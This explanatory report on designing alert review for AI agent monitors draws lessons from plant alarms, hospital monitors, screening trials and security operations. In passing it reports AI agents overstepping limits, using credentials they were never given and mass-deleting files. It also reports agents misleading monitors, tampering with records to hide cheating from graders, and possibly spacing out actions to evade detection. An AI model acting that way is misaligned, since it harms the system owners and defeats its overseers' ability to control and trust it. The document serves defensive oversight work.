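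Grouping flags can hide a second, more serious problem behind the first. For example, an agent that has been retrying a blocked command for an hour might start deleting files. The monitor should interrupt the person again if a later flag involves a worse consequence or a different system.

### Alarm rationalization, step by step

A plant's operators and engineers usually review its alarms together, one at a time. AIChE, a professional body for chemical engineers, says the aim is for operators to believe that every alarm is valid and needs a response. The group roughly follows these steps.

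1. List every signal that interrupts someone now, along with any that people want to add.
2. For each one, write down what would happen if nobody responded. If the answer is "nothing much", it should not be an alarm.
3. Write down what the person should do. "Be aware of it" is a reason to put the signal on a display or in a log.
4. Compare the time available before harm occurs with the time a person needs to notice the alarm, work out the cause and act.
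5. Set the priority from how severe the harm is and how soon it could happen.
6. Record the decision and the reasons, remove the rejected alarms, and require a review before anyone changes the list.

The fourth step can show that an alarm is useless even when the danger is real. Suppose a tank's level is rising by two percentage points a minute, and an operator needs ten minutes to notice the alarm, find the right valve and close it. The alarm has to sound by the time the tank is 80% full. If the level can rise by 20 points a minute, even an empty tank will overflow before the operator has finished, so the plant needs an automatic valve.

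People tend to regard the equipment they look after as important, so if each engineer sets alarm priorities by instinct, a plant can easily end up with mostly high ones. Under a shared rule, each engineer has to explain what the harm is and why the response cannot wait.

### Rationalizing one AI flag

In the earlier example, a coding agent cannot reach a file and logs in with a credential its user never meant it to have. A monitor flags that "an agent used a credential it was not given". Whether this should interrupt someone depends on details missing from the flag.

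If nobody responds, the agent can read or change anything the credential gives access to. The danger may outlast the session, because the credential could now be in a transcript or file where another agent can find it. The responder must disable the credential, check what the account has done since the agent first used it, and tell the people who run the affected system. Reading the transcript is part of that work, but it does not limit the harm.

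Reviewers have little time to respond. The Claude Mythos 5 run from Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents included 1,881 actions. If it lasted between 10 and 34 hours, the agent acted once every 19 to 65 seconds on average. At that pace, an agent would take another 28 to 94 actions during a 30-minute wait for a reviewer.

A person is therefore too slow to prevent the next few actions. If those actions could do serious damage, software should suspend the credential immediately, in line with the Milford Haven investigators' advice against relying on an operator's response. A person still needs to respond quickly, because suspending the credential won't recover any data the agent has copied or disable any second account it has created.

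The alarm also needs an owner who can disable credentials at any hour. The employee who launched the agent can help explain what it was allowed to do, but may be asleep or eager to finish the job. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* describes a simple arrangement at a physics laboratory.

A 2025 paper describes a system in which one coordinator carries a dedicated phone and a dispatcher has a ranked list of other experts to call about critical alarms. Critical alarms go out at any hour, while the rest wait until business hours begin.

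Once the team has answered these questions, the single flag turns into several. The response times below are illustrative.

| What happened | Required action | Time available | Owner | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The login worked on a live internal or outside system | Disable the credential, check the account's activity, notify the system's owner | 15 minutes, after automatic suspension | On-call security engineer | High-priority alarm |
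| The login failed, but the credential may still be valid elsewhere | Replace the credential and find out how the agent got it | Same day | Security team | Medium-priority alarm in working hours |
| The login worked only in a sealed, disposable test environment | Read the transcript and decide whether the behavior needs study | One week | Evaluation team | Ordinary queue |
| The agent had permission, or the login was part of a staged test | None | No limit | Nobody on call | Log only |

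Suppose the original rule raises 50 flags a week, of which three belong in the first row and five in the second. If all 50 interrupted the on-call engineer, 47 would be false alarms or could wait at least until later in the day, and the engineer would have good reason to ignore them. With the table, the engineer gets three high-priority alarms a week.

When an event doesn't trigger an alarm, the log should record the agent, the credential it used, the system it opened and why nobody received an alarm. An investigator can then look up earlier events when a serious alarm arrives. The team should also check a sample of these entries, because the monitor may still accept a permission that someone has withdrawn.

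To sort logins this way, the monitor needs a list of the credentials each task may use, or it will have to guess from the transcript. It also needs network records to determine whether a system is live. A model's own description is not enough, since it misled Anthropic's monitors in the Claude Mythos 5 case. If the monitor cannot determine which row applies, the team should treat the login as a login to a live system until someone has checked.

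### Behavior that nobody has listed

Rationalization depends on a team's ability to list what might go wrong. Chemical engineers know their equipment and have decades of accident reports, but a new AI model may do something that no earlier model did. Nobody would have thought to write a rule for an agent that answers repeated questions about the time with instructions to delete security keys, as one of OpenAI's agents did. A team that requires every flag to have a known consequence and a defined response could discard the first sign of an unfamiliar problem.

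Some alarms should trigger on effects, such as deleting data that nobody should delete, sending files outside the company, or switching off a monitor. A team can list these effects in advance, even though it can't list every reason an agent might cause them or every route it might take. These alarms can catch a new kind of behavior, as long as it leads to an effect that someone thought of.

The team needs a catch-all category for strange behavior that has no visible effect yet. A monitor or reviewer should be able to put a flag there because the behavior is hard to explain, without naming a harm. These flags would not normally interrupt anyone, since nobody can say what the response should be. But if harm appears to be continuing, the flag should go to the person on call, who can start by containing the harm.

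The category needs its own owner and review time. Otherwise, reviewers will pass over its flags for ones that show an obvious danger, as probably happened with the flags on Mythos Preview's mass deletions. On a busy day with a shared queue, a reviewer will sensibly read about a stolen credential before an odd remark.

For example, if one researcher spends four hours a week on the category, at half an hour per transcript, they can read eight. If 20 arrive, the researcher could group similar ones, choose eight at random from different groups, and report how many went unread. The researcher would then close each transcript they read with a reason, send it for further study, or propose a new alarm. A behavior that keeps turning up should get its own rule, with a consequence and an owner like any other rule.

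Reviewers can end up using a catch-all for flags they don't want to decide on. The owner should send back any flags that fit an existing rule and ask for more time if the unread share keeps growing. Extra time is especially useful in the first weeks after a new model arrives, when the list of known behaviors is most likely to be out of date.

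## Changing thresholds, delays and repeated alerts

A team that has decided which signals should interrupt someone may still receive more flags than it can read. It can raise a threshold, delay an alert to see whether the problem persists, or stop the monitor from repeating the same alert. Any of these changes can also remove a real warning. Hospitals have tried all three on their bedside monitors and greatly reduced the number of alarms, but there is much less evidence that patients became safer.

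### How Johns Hopkins quieted its monitors

Johns Hopkins Hospital began working on its alarms in 2006, after a few incidents involving patients. The AAMI Foundation's *Using Data to Drive Alarm System Improvement Efforts* (2012) reports that a 12-day count found 350 alarms per bed per day, and that one intensive care unit averaged 771. A committee went through the monitor settings with the nurses and doctors in charge of each unit and asked what they did when a particular alarm went off. If they did nothing, the committee usually turned off the sound and left only a message on the screen.

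The committee made small changes to about 300 settings, including the limits at which alarms sounded. On six units, alarm signals per bed per day fell by 24% to 74%. The committee met weekly for about ten months to get through all the monitored units, and the hospital had already spent two years learning how to extract useful data from its monitors.

The hospital also bought software that could delay notifications. ECRI, an organization that evaluates medical technology, gives the example of a noncritical alarm that reaches staff only if it lasts a minute, so problems that quickly correct themselves don't interrupt anyone.

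*Monitor alarm fatigue* (Graham and Cvach, 2010) reported a 43% drop in critical alarms in a hospital's pilot project. Nurses had learned to set limits for individual patients, but the hospital also changed the default settings and introduced a new alarm policy, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

New settings did not help everywhere. In the cardiac surgery intensive care unit, 86% of alarms were warnings from blood-oxygen sensors, and HealthExec's *Nixing A Nuisance* reports that this share barely changed after the adjustments. The hospital blamed the equipment and raised the problem with its suppliers.

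### How Boston Medical Center removed its warning alarms

Linson (2014) explains in *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* that the only alarms that preceded life-threatening heart rhythms at Boston Medical Center were "warnings". These ranked below "crisis" alarms, which required an immediate response. A nurse who had learned to ignore warnings could therefore miss the start of an emergency.

The hospital moved alarms for slow heartbeats, fast heartbeats and heart-rate limits into the crisis class. It also reset the limits to levels that justified a response, such as a heart rate below 45, according to AMN Healthcare. Many other low-level alarms disappeared, and nurses adjusted the settings for individual patients. Nurses now had to respond to every remaining alarm, which presumably gave them a reason to correct a badly chosen limit the first time it set off a needless alarm.

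On the 24-bed cardiac unit where the hospital tested the changes, alarms fell 89%, from 88,000 a week to 10,000, or from about 524 per bed per day to 60. When the hospital extended the changes to all its medical and surgical units, the total fell 60%, from 1 million a week to 400,000, according to Fox News' *Boston hospital works to eliminate alarm fatigue*. An AI team should also expect a smaller improvement when it extends a change beyond the noisy monitor where it first tried it.

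### Whether patients became safer

ECRI concluded that Johns Hopkins had reduced alarms without compromising patient safety, but its figures are counts of alarms, which could fall because the hospital removed useful alarms as well as useless ones. The hospital did not know its exact false-alarm rate because its data contained numbers without the underlying heart and breathing traces.

Linson says Boston's changes improved safety, but the pilot lasted only six weeks, which is too short to measure rare emergencies. A unit that normally has one cardiac arrest a month has about a one-in-four chance of having none in any six-week period.

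Some projects have tracked what happened to patients. Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire set wide limits on its heart-rate and oxygen monitors so that they sounded only for events that called for a rescue. MDedge's *Three Tips for Decreasing Alarm Fatigue* reports fewer rescues and fewer transfers to intensive care afterward. These are the outcomes that matter, but closer monitoring may have contributed to the improvement as much as the quieter settings did.

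The wider evidence is thin. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016) reviewed eight studies of attempts to reduce hospital monitor alarms and called wider limits and delays promising but unproven. Many of the studies had a high risk of bias. PSNet adds that few studies have measured how much harm alert fatigue causes, so it is hard to calculate how much harm reducing it would prevent.

Fewer alarms may not reduce alarm fatigue among staff. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) tested new default alarm settings and a training session in an intensive care unit. As their title indicates, *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, the combination was not enough.

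The hospital projects are good evidence that a team can remove a large share of its alarms with modest effort, but weak evidence that it will then catch more real problems. An AI company that copies them has to measure for itself whether it catches more.

### Prescribing alerts

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts with another. PSNet reports that doctors override the vast majority of these warnings, including "critical" ones about potentially severe harm. Many overrides are correct, since most warnings have no clinical importance. But in one hospital, a teenager received 38 times the proper dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the ordering doctor to ignore the alerts.

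PSNet recommends that only severe warnings interrupt the doctor, and that the software tailor warnings to the patient. For example, a warning about a drug that can damage the kidneys might appear only for patients whose test results indicate a high risk. Similarly, an AI monitor can give a connection to the public internet much more weight in an evaluation that is supposed to be sealed off than in a web-research task.

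Repeated alerts seem to contribute to alarm fatigue. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined records from 112 primary care clinicians. About a quarter of the drug alerts and a third of the reminders about recommended care repeated one the clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders, and 30% less likely for each additional reminder during a visit.

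The clinicians' overall workload made no measurable difference, and acceptance of newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. This suggests that the clinicians had too many uninformative messages to sort through at once, and had not simply become less responsive to alerts over the years. The study observed ordinary practice instead of assigning alerts at random, so other differences between clinicians or patients could explain some of the pattern. Still, removing repeated alerts is one of the safer ways to shorten an alert queue, because the first alert already contains the information.

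### Delays and repeats in AI monitoring

A delayed alert suits behavior that often stops by itself and does little harm in the meantime. If an agent tries a blocked command once and then does something else, a log entry is probably enough. The monitor could notify someone only if the agent tries again within ten minutes.

The same delay would be a mistake for an agent that is deleting files or uploading data. At the pace of the Claude Mythos 5 run described earlier, even a one-minute delay would let the agent take one to three more actions. An AI model might also learn to space out its attempts, so the monitor should count them over the whole session as well as over ten minutes.

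Repeated alerts need different handling. Suppose 400 of a week's 1,018 flags concern one agent that keeps opening the same harmless configuration file. At six minutes each, a reviewer would need 40 hours to read them separately. The reviewer could instead close the first flag and have the software close matching ones automatically.

If the first decision was wrong, the software repeats the mistake 399 times, so a second person should confirm the decision before it applies to other flags. The decision should apply only to flags with the same agent, file and rule, and it should expire when the agent gets a new model or new permissions.

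In a hospital project by Lehet, Lopez and colleagues, nurses received a phone message when one of their patients exceeded the unit's average number of alarms per bed per day, so they could adjust that patient's alarm limits. The total duration of alarms fell across four units. An AI team could similarly notify the owner of a monitoring rule when one agent produces an unusually high number of flags. The owner should read several of those flags before changing the rule, since the agent may really be misbehaving.

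### Setting a threshold by cost

A team can choose a threshold by comparing the cost of a miss with the cost of a useless review. Let p be the probability that a session with a given score is a real problem. Let F be the cost of reviewing a harmless session, and M the harm that reviewing a real one would prevent, after subtracting the cost of that review. Flagging the session is worthwhile if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or:

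p > F / (F + M)

If a review costs $10 and catching a real problem prevents $10,000 of harm, the monitor should flag any session with more than about a 0.1% chance of containing a real problem. The harm figure includes only harm that the team can still prevent. If the agent finished its work yesterday and the damage is permanent, that figure may be small even though the incident was serious.

A monitor's score is usually not a probability, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of such sessions are real problems. When real cases are rare, it is easier to compare how often a score occurs in known problems and in ordinary sessions. If b is the base rate and L is how many times more common the score is among real problems than among harmless sessions, Bayes' rule turns the condition into:

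L > (F / M) × (1 − b) / b

With 10 real problems in a million sessions and the same costs, L has to be above about 100, meaning the score must be about 100 times more common among real problems than among other sessions. If a new model misbehaves ten times as often, L only has to be above about 10. A team that keeps its old threshold after a new model arrives may therefore be too strict about which sessions it flags.

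Whether a looser threshold is worth its extra flags also depends on how much harm a missed problem does and how much work each flag takes to review. Suppose a monitor checks a million sessions, 10 of which are real problems, and the team can choose between two thresholds.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real problems flagged, on average | 9.5 | 8 |
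| Harmless sessions flagged | About 10,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | 0.09% | 0.8% |
| Real problems found by reading 1,000 flags at random | About 1 | About 8 |
| Real problems found by reading the 1,000 highest scores | About 8 | About 8 |

Moving from the strict setting to the loose one adds about 9,000 harmless flags and catches 1.5 more real problems. That is 6,000 extra reviews for each additional problem, or 600 hours at six minutes each. At $10 a review, the loose setting is worthwhile only if catching a problem prevents more than $60,000 of harm. The loose setting's average of about 1,050 harmless flags per real one greatly understates the number of reviews needed to catch each additional problem.

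### Reading in order of score

The calculation above assumes that the team reads every flag. If the team has time to read only 1,000, it can miss more real problems with the loose setting than with the strict one. The loose setting produces about 10,000 flags, so a random 1,000 of them will contain about one of the 9.5 real problems. With the strict setting, the team reads nearly all the flags and finds about eight.

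Reading the flags in order of score removes this disadvantage. Both settings use the same scores, so the first 1,000 flags are almost exactly the same sessions either way, and the team finds about eight problems. If the team gets more time under the loose setting, it can continue through about 9,000 more flags, which contain another 1.5 real problems on average.

Sorting flags by score works only if the scores differ. If a monitor rates sessions from 1 to 10 and gives all 10,000 flags a 9, sorting them doesn't show which to review first.

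The highest score may also belong to a trivial problem. A flag with a 30% chance of being a $100 problem has an expected cost of $30, while one with a 2% chance of being a $100,000 problem has an expected cost of $2,000. The team should rank flags by probability multiplied by preventable harm, which would put the second flag first. Tools that rank items for review already exist. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, describes a Google service that classifies images and videos and assigns each a review priority.

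A ranked queue still has a threshold, which is the score of the last flag the reviewer reads. This threshold rises on busy days, when there are more flags but no more time to read them. The team should record it each day, because a flag that would be read on a quiet day may go unread after a model release. Any alert that has to interrupt a person or stop an agent also needs a fixed threshold, because it can't wait until the day's list is complete.

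### A ranked list in public health

*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group at Carnegie Mellon University switched from alerts to a ranked list when monitoring public health data for outbreaks and reporting errors. The new system handles up to 5 million data points a day. The earlier statistical alerts had produced thousands of items daily, and reviewers stopped using them. They searched the data by hand instead, guided by intuition and news reports, and missed important events, especially in smaller regions.

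The alerts had another fault that people watching AI monitors would recognize. When several alerts in a row were uninteresting, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the day was calm or someone had set the thresholds badly. A ranked list makes this easier to judge, because if the top items are uninteresting, the ones below probably are too.

With the new system, reviewers recorded events 54 times as fast as they had by hand. They recorded up to 49 in a session, compared with one or two before. The new system was five times as fast as a ranked list alone, which implies that ranking made reviewers roughly 11 times as fast as working by hand and that the rest of the gain came from filters, maps and a better interface.

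The evidence supports ranking as a way to keep people engaged, but it comes from only three reviewers, and the 54-fold figure compares ranking with manual searching, not with reading the alerts in order. Joshi and colleagues also measured how many events the reviewers recorded, not what share of the real events they found.

Ranking can also hide a whole group of cases if their scores are consistently too low. Officials and other users of the data had worried about this, because older alerting methods penalized small counts and so neglected small populations. An AI team can guard against it by also reviewing a random sample of cases from farther down the list.

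### OpenAI's image classifier

Moving a threshold trades misses for false alarms, but a better detector can reduce one without increasing the other. In November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier for detecting images of child sexual abuse. In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that it would flag 48% fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the existing tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag about 520, of which about 100 would be abusive, and precision would rise from 10% to about 19%.

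Reviewers therefore see about half as much distressing material for each image they report. Raising the old tool's threshold could also have halved the number of flags, but it would probably have missed some abusive images. In signal detection terms, changing the threshold shifts the criterion, while a better detector increases sensitivity.

The two tools find a similar number of images by this estimate, but they may not find the same ones. The new tool could find 10 that the old one missed and miss 10 that the old one found. A team replacing a monitor should run both monitors for a while and read the flags that only the old one raises.

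Averages can also hide large differences between groups. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported groups. It therefore missed images in the first group about two and a half to four times as often as those in the others. OpenAI published these figures, without which a buyer would see only a respectable average. An AI company could likewise check whether its monitors catch less in some of its users' languages.

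Results also vary with the traffic. At one company that tried the classifier early, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images. At another, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The two figures measure different things, but a difference in base rates alone could produce a gap that large. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), from a nonprofit that builds free safety tools, says that precision on real traffic can differ greatly from precision on a test set. An organization should therefore measure precision on a sample of its own images before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

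### When a miss could be catastrophic

The best argument for a loose threshold is that some misses are far worse than any number of wasted hours. If a review costs $10 and a miss could cost $1 billion, then under the cost rule the monitor should flag anything with more than a one-in-100-million chance of being real. In the example above, a session chosen at random already has a one-in-100,000 chance, so someone should read every session unless the monitor gives very strong evidence that it is harmless.

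Reading a million sessions at six minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about 76 people reading 30 hours a week, 44 weeks a year. If the team has time for only 1,000 reviews, a looser threshold adds flags without adding reviews. When people read the queue at random or oldest first, the extra flags make a serious one harder to reach. Reviewers may also come to expect false alarms, and the experiments on false alarms suggest that they would then respond more slowly to a real one. The serious harm a miss can cause justifies paying for more reviews or a better monitor, rather than loosening the threshold.

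A loose threshold is easier to justify if the team reads flags with the highest scores first, because the extra flags then require little beyond storage. A monitor may score an unfamiliar kind of misbehavior as only slightly suspicious, and a loose threshold gives the team some chance of finding it in a random sample of flags.

The team can also use a loose threshold where a catastrophe is possible and keep the strict one everywhere else. Suppose 2,000 of the million sessions involve agents that can reach the files containing the company's most powerful model. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the loose threshold adds about 20 false alarms, which one person can read in two hours.

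Companies may also keep thresholds low to avoid blame. PSNet notes that makers of prescribing software have been reluctant to remove alerts because they could be liable if a patient was harmed without a warning. Someone who raises an AI monitor's threshold could similarly be blamed for a miss, while nobody gets blamed for one more useless flag. A manager can reduce this pressure by approving in writing both the change and the number of misses the team expects.

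### Testing a change first

Before raising a threshold, a team should test the new setting on every real problem it has on record. If the old setting caught 60 and the new one still catches all of them, the team can be 95% confident that the new setting misses no more than about 5% of the problems the old one would catch. This estimate applies only to problems similar to those on record.

Reading a random sample of the flags that the change would remove is a weaker test, because so few of them point to real problems. In the example above, a sample of 300 from the roughly 9,000 removed flags would have only about a 5% chance of including a real problem. The sample can still show which rules produce the most useless flags.

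After the change, the team should track a measure that would get worse if the change went too far. In a Mayo Clinic unit for newborns, McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues aimed to cut self-resolving low-oxygen-type alarms from 14 to seven per patient-hour (*Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 2021). They also tracked how much time the infants spent in the target oxygen range, so that they would notice if fewer alarms led to worse care. For an AI monitor, the equivalent could be the share of planted cases that reviewers catch and how long they take to reach them. The team should decide in advance how much worse either can get before it restores the old threshold.

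## Using AI models for the first review

If a team still has more flags than it can read after changing its thresholds, it can have an AI model read them first. A model can get through a week's queue in minutes, and it doesn't become less accurate over a shift. But it applies the same judgment to every flag, so one blind spot can lead it to dismiss every flag of a certain kind. The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do with a flag.

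### Four ways to use a model

| What the model does | Errors a person can still catch | Errors a person will probably not catch |
|---|---|---|
| Closes flags it rates as harmless | Harmless flags that it passes on | Real problems that it closes |
| Ranks flags | Any error on a flag the person has time to read | Real problems ranked below the last flag the person reads |
| Summarizes flags | Claims that clash with other records the person sees | Facts that the summary leaves out |
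| Acts as a second reader | The model's errors, where the two disagree | Problems that both miss |

Letting a model close flags saves the most time. Suppose it closes 950 of the 1,018 weekly flags in the running example, including two of the 18 real ones. At six minutes a flag, the reviewers save 95 hours. They can correct the model if it sends them a harmless flag, but they won't see the two real problems it closed unless someone re-reads closed flags. A random sample of 300 of the 950 has only about a 53% chance of including at least one of them.

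Ranking is safer because every flag stays available. However, a flag that nobody has time to reach is closed in all but name.

A misleading summary can be hard to spot. If an agent copies a credential into a file during a long debugging session, a model's summary might include only that the agent fixed a failing test after several attempts. That is true, but it gives the reviewer no reason to open the transcript. Ordinary software can help by listing, next to the summary, the files the agent deleted, the credentials it used and the addresses it contacted. The list comes from logs, so it doesn't depend on which events the model includes in its summary.

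Checking a summary also takes time. Ndichu and colleagues propose a measure for this, net investigation velocity:

NIV = T(manual) / (T(infer) + T(verify) + T(switch) + T(residual))

NIV divides the time a person needs without AI by the total time spent running the model, verifying its output, switching between tools, and doing any remaining work. If a flag takes six minutes by hand, and the four parts take 0.5, 2, 0.5 and 1 minutes, NIV is 1.5 and the model speeds up the work. If verifying the summary against the full transcript takes five minutes instead, NIV falls to about 0.86 and the reviewer would be faster without the model. A team that reports very large time savings from summaries should find out whether anyone still checks the summaries.

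A second reader examines the same flag separately, and either reader can escalate it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement saves reading time only if the model replaces one of the people.

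In all four arrangements, the agent under review may try to deceive the model reviewing it. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes agents that sometimes tried to erase or tamper with records of their work to hide cheating from an automated grader. The attempts OpenAI observed did not change the logs that its graders and monitors read. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents tried to fool human reviewers, but a company that hands the first review to a model may give agents more reason to learn how to fool that model.

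### The MASAI trial

The strongest outside evidence comes from breast cancer screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to find enough radiologists. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could take over some of the reading.

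*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which software randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored below 10, and two read each one that scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

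At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the AI never closed a case by itself. When the AI failed to score an image, the radiologists used the usual procedure. An AI team needs a similar rule, so that flags go to people instead of being lost when the reviewing model crashes.

| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
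| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In the AI group, the radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women found a smaller difference, 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women against 5.1, which could have been chance. Hernström's team suggests that the radiologists may have improved with practice, and may have come to trust the AI more as follow-up tests confirmed cancers. People who review safety flags seldom get that kind of feedback.

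Finding more cancers is not enough to show that screening works better, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report that this rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, which they narrowly did.

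The result does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 cases in the AI group and 93 in the other group. That is 11 fewer, even though radiologists in the AI group had found 76 more cancers at screening. Some of those 76 would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused symptoms. An AI company could similarly overestimate the benefit of a monitor that raises more flags if many of the additional flags concern trivial misbehavior.

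The trial tested a combination of changes, so it can't show which one helped. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start, and the researchers hoped that a high score would make them search harder and a low one would make them less likely to raise false alarms. If this worked, it eased the low-prevalence effect by showing radiologists which images were more likely to contain something. But the marks on the images may have helped more than the scores.

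The trial also used one brand of software and one make of mammography machine, in a country whose radiologists recall few women. The software's maker had calibrated it to give about 10% of mammograms a score of 10, but only 7.2% received one. An AI team should likewise check a model's scores on its own traffic before deciding how many people it needs.

### Why AI safety review is harder to validate

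In MASAI, a biopsy or surgery could show whether a recalled woman had cancer. Cancers that radiologists missed often became apparent within two years, and the regional cancer registry recorded them. The researchers could therefore count missed cancers without relying on the judgment of the radiologists or the AI.

No such registry exists for AI misbehavior. If a model wrongly closes a flag about a copied credential, the company may never learn of the mistake. If the model escalates the flag, specialists still have to decide what the agent did and whether it mattered, and they can disagree. Planted test cases only partly make up for the lack of a registry.

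A company could still run a randomized trial. It might assign half its flags to AI-supported review and half to two people, then have specialists study a random sample from each half in depth. To match MASAI's AI group, each half would need about 420 real problems. That would take about 47,500 flags in total, or 47 weeks, at the running example's rate of 18 real problems in 1,018 flags. By then the company would probably have replaced both the reviewing model and the agents it reviews. MASAI had a milder version of this problem, since a newer version of the software already existed when its main results appeared in 2026.

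Reading mammograms is also a different kind of task from reviewing transcripts. *Augmentation or erosion?* separates perceptual tasks, such as spotting a tumor in an image, from open-ended reasoning, such as combining scattered information into a diagnosis. Deciding whether an agent had permission to use a credential is closer to open-ended reasoning. The MASAI result is therefore good evidence that AI can safely reduce the number of human readings in one screening program, but only weak evidence that it can do the same for transcript review.

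### Evidence from security operations

Security analysts' work is closer to flag review, but the studies of AI assistance are weaker. Ndichu and colleagues examined 87 studies of AI that filters, ranks, groups or explains security alerts. Only nine used real operational data or a live deployment. Another 65 relied on public benchmarks or detailed simulations, and 13 had only limited or preliminary evidence. Four of the nine stronger studies shared authors with the survey. Ndichu and colleagues disclose this and report that leaving those four out does not change the overall pattern.

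In one company's alert system, an AI screener caught 99.6% of highly critical alerts with a false-positive rate of 0.001%. Another system, DeepCASE, cut analysts' workload by about 90% by grouping similar sequences of events so an analyst could label each group once. But these reported figures come from particular settings, and according to the survey, such results "should be treated as upper bounds".

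The benchmarks have several faults:

- Many contain raw network traffic instead of the alerts an analyst would see.
- Their labels usually record whether an event was an attack, not what an analyst decided or how long the decision took. The survey found no public dataset that fully supports a test of alert ranking.
- Some studies train a model on data from after the test period, which makes it look better at predicting than it would have been.
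- Seventy-nine of the 87 studies tested a system in only one environment, and only one tested across two. A model might learn that a certain computer is always harmless because it happens to run one company's security scans.

Tired analysts can also mislabel the alerts that a model learns from. For example, if Anthropic trained a model on its reviewers' past decisions about training environments, the model could learn to repeat their mistaken dismissals.

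The survey includes two workplace studies of language models. In one, 45 security analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months, most often to understand or write commands. In the other, Microsoft tested its own product and found that novices worked about 26% faster and were 7% more accurate with AI help. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models AI companies now use as monitors, so these results probably understate what a current model can do. But using a better model does not make an unrealistic test more realistic, and the survey concludes that the evidence does not yet support letting AI make critical security decisions alone.

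### Over-trust in automation

A person who checks a model's work may stop checking carefully. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, distinguishes two related problems. Complacency means checking an automated system too little, typically because other tasks compete for attention. Automation bias means using the system's advice as a shortcut instead of weighing the evidence.

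Automation bias can lead a reviewer to overlook a stolen credential because the model did not flag it (an omission error), or to shut down a legitimate account because the model wrongly flagged a theft (a commission error). Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and novices make these errors, and that training and instructions do not reliably prevent them.

A dependable system can make complacency worse. In an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people noticed far fewer failures of an automated system when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A reviewer who has agreed with a model's last 500 summaries has a sensible reason to skim the next one, and may miss an error in it.

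The MASAI radiologists often overruled the AI. It rated 655 mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. This is good evidence that the radiologists didn't blindly agree with alarms, but it doesn't show how often a low score led a radiologist to overlook a cancer.

In the trial, radiologists also read each image before turning on the AI's marks. An AI team could similarly show reviewers the transcript and its priority, then reveal the model's verdict once they have recorded their own. This takes longer than starting from the verdict, so a team might reserve it for serious flags and a random sample of the rest.

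A team can measure how much reviewers over-trust the model by attaching wrong verdicts to some planted cases. If reviewers catch 80% of planted problems when they see no verdict but only 50% when the verdict is "harmless", the wrong verdict causes them to miss another 30% of the problems.

### When two reviewers miss the same problem

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of real problems, and either can escalate a flag alone. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer misses a tenth of the problems the first one misses, so together they miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

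That figure is too optimistic if some problems are hard for both reviewers to find. In every row of the table, each reviewer misses 100 of 1,000 real problems. Some problems are so well hidden that both reviewers always miss them, and misses on the rest are independent.

| Problems hidden from both | Problems both miss | Share of all problems missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1% |
| 20 | About 27 | 2.7% |
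| 50 | About 53 | 5.3% |
| 100 | 100 | 10% |

In the last row, the second reviewer adds nothing, although each reviewer alone looks just as accurate as in the first row.

The 1% figure also depends on letting either reviewer escalate a flag. If the model can close flags before a person sees them, a real problem is escalated only if both reviewers recognize it. That happens 81% of the time if their misses are independent, so the team misses 19% of real problems instead of 1%. For serious problems, it is safer to let the model escalate a flag by itself than to let it close one by itself.

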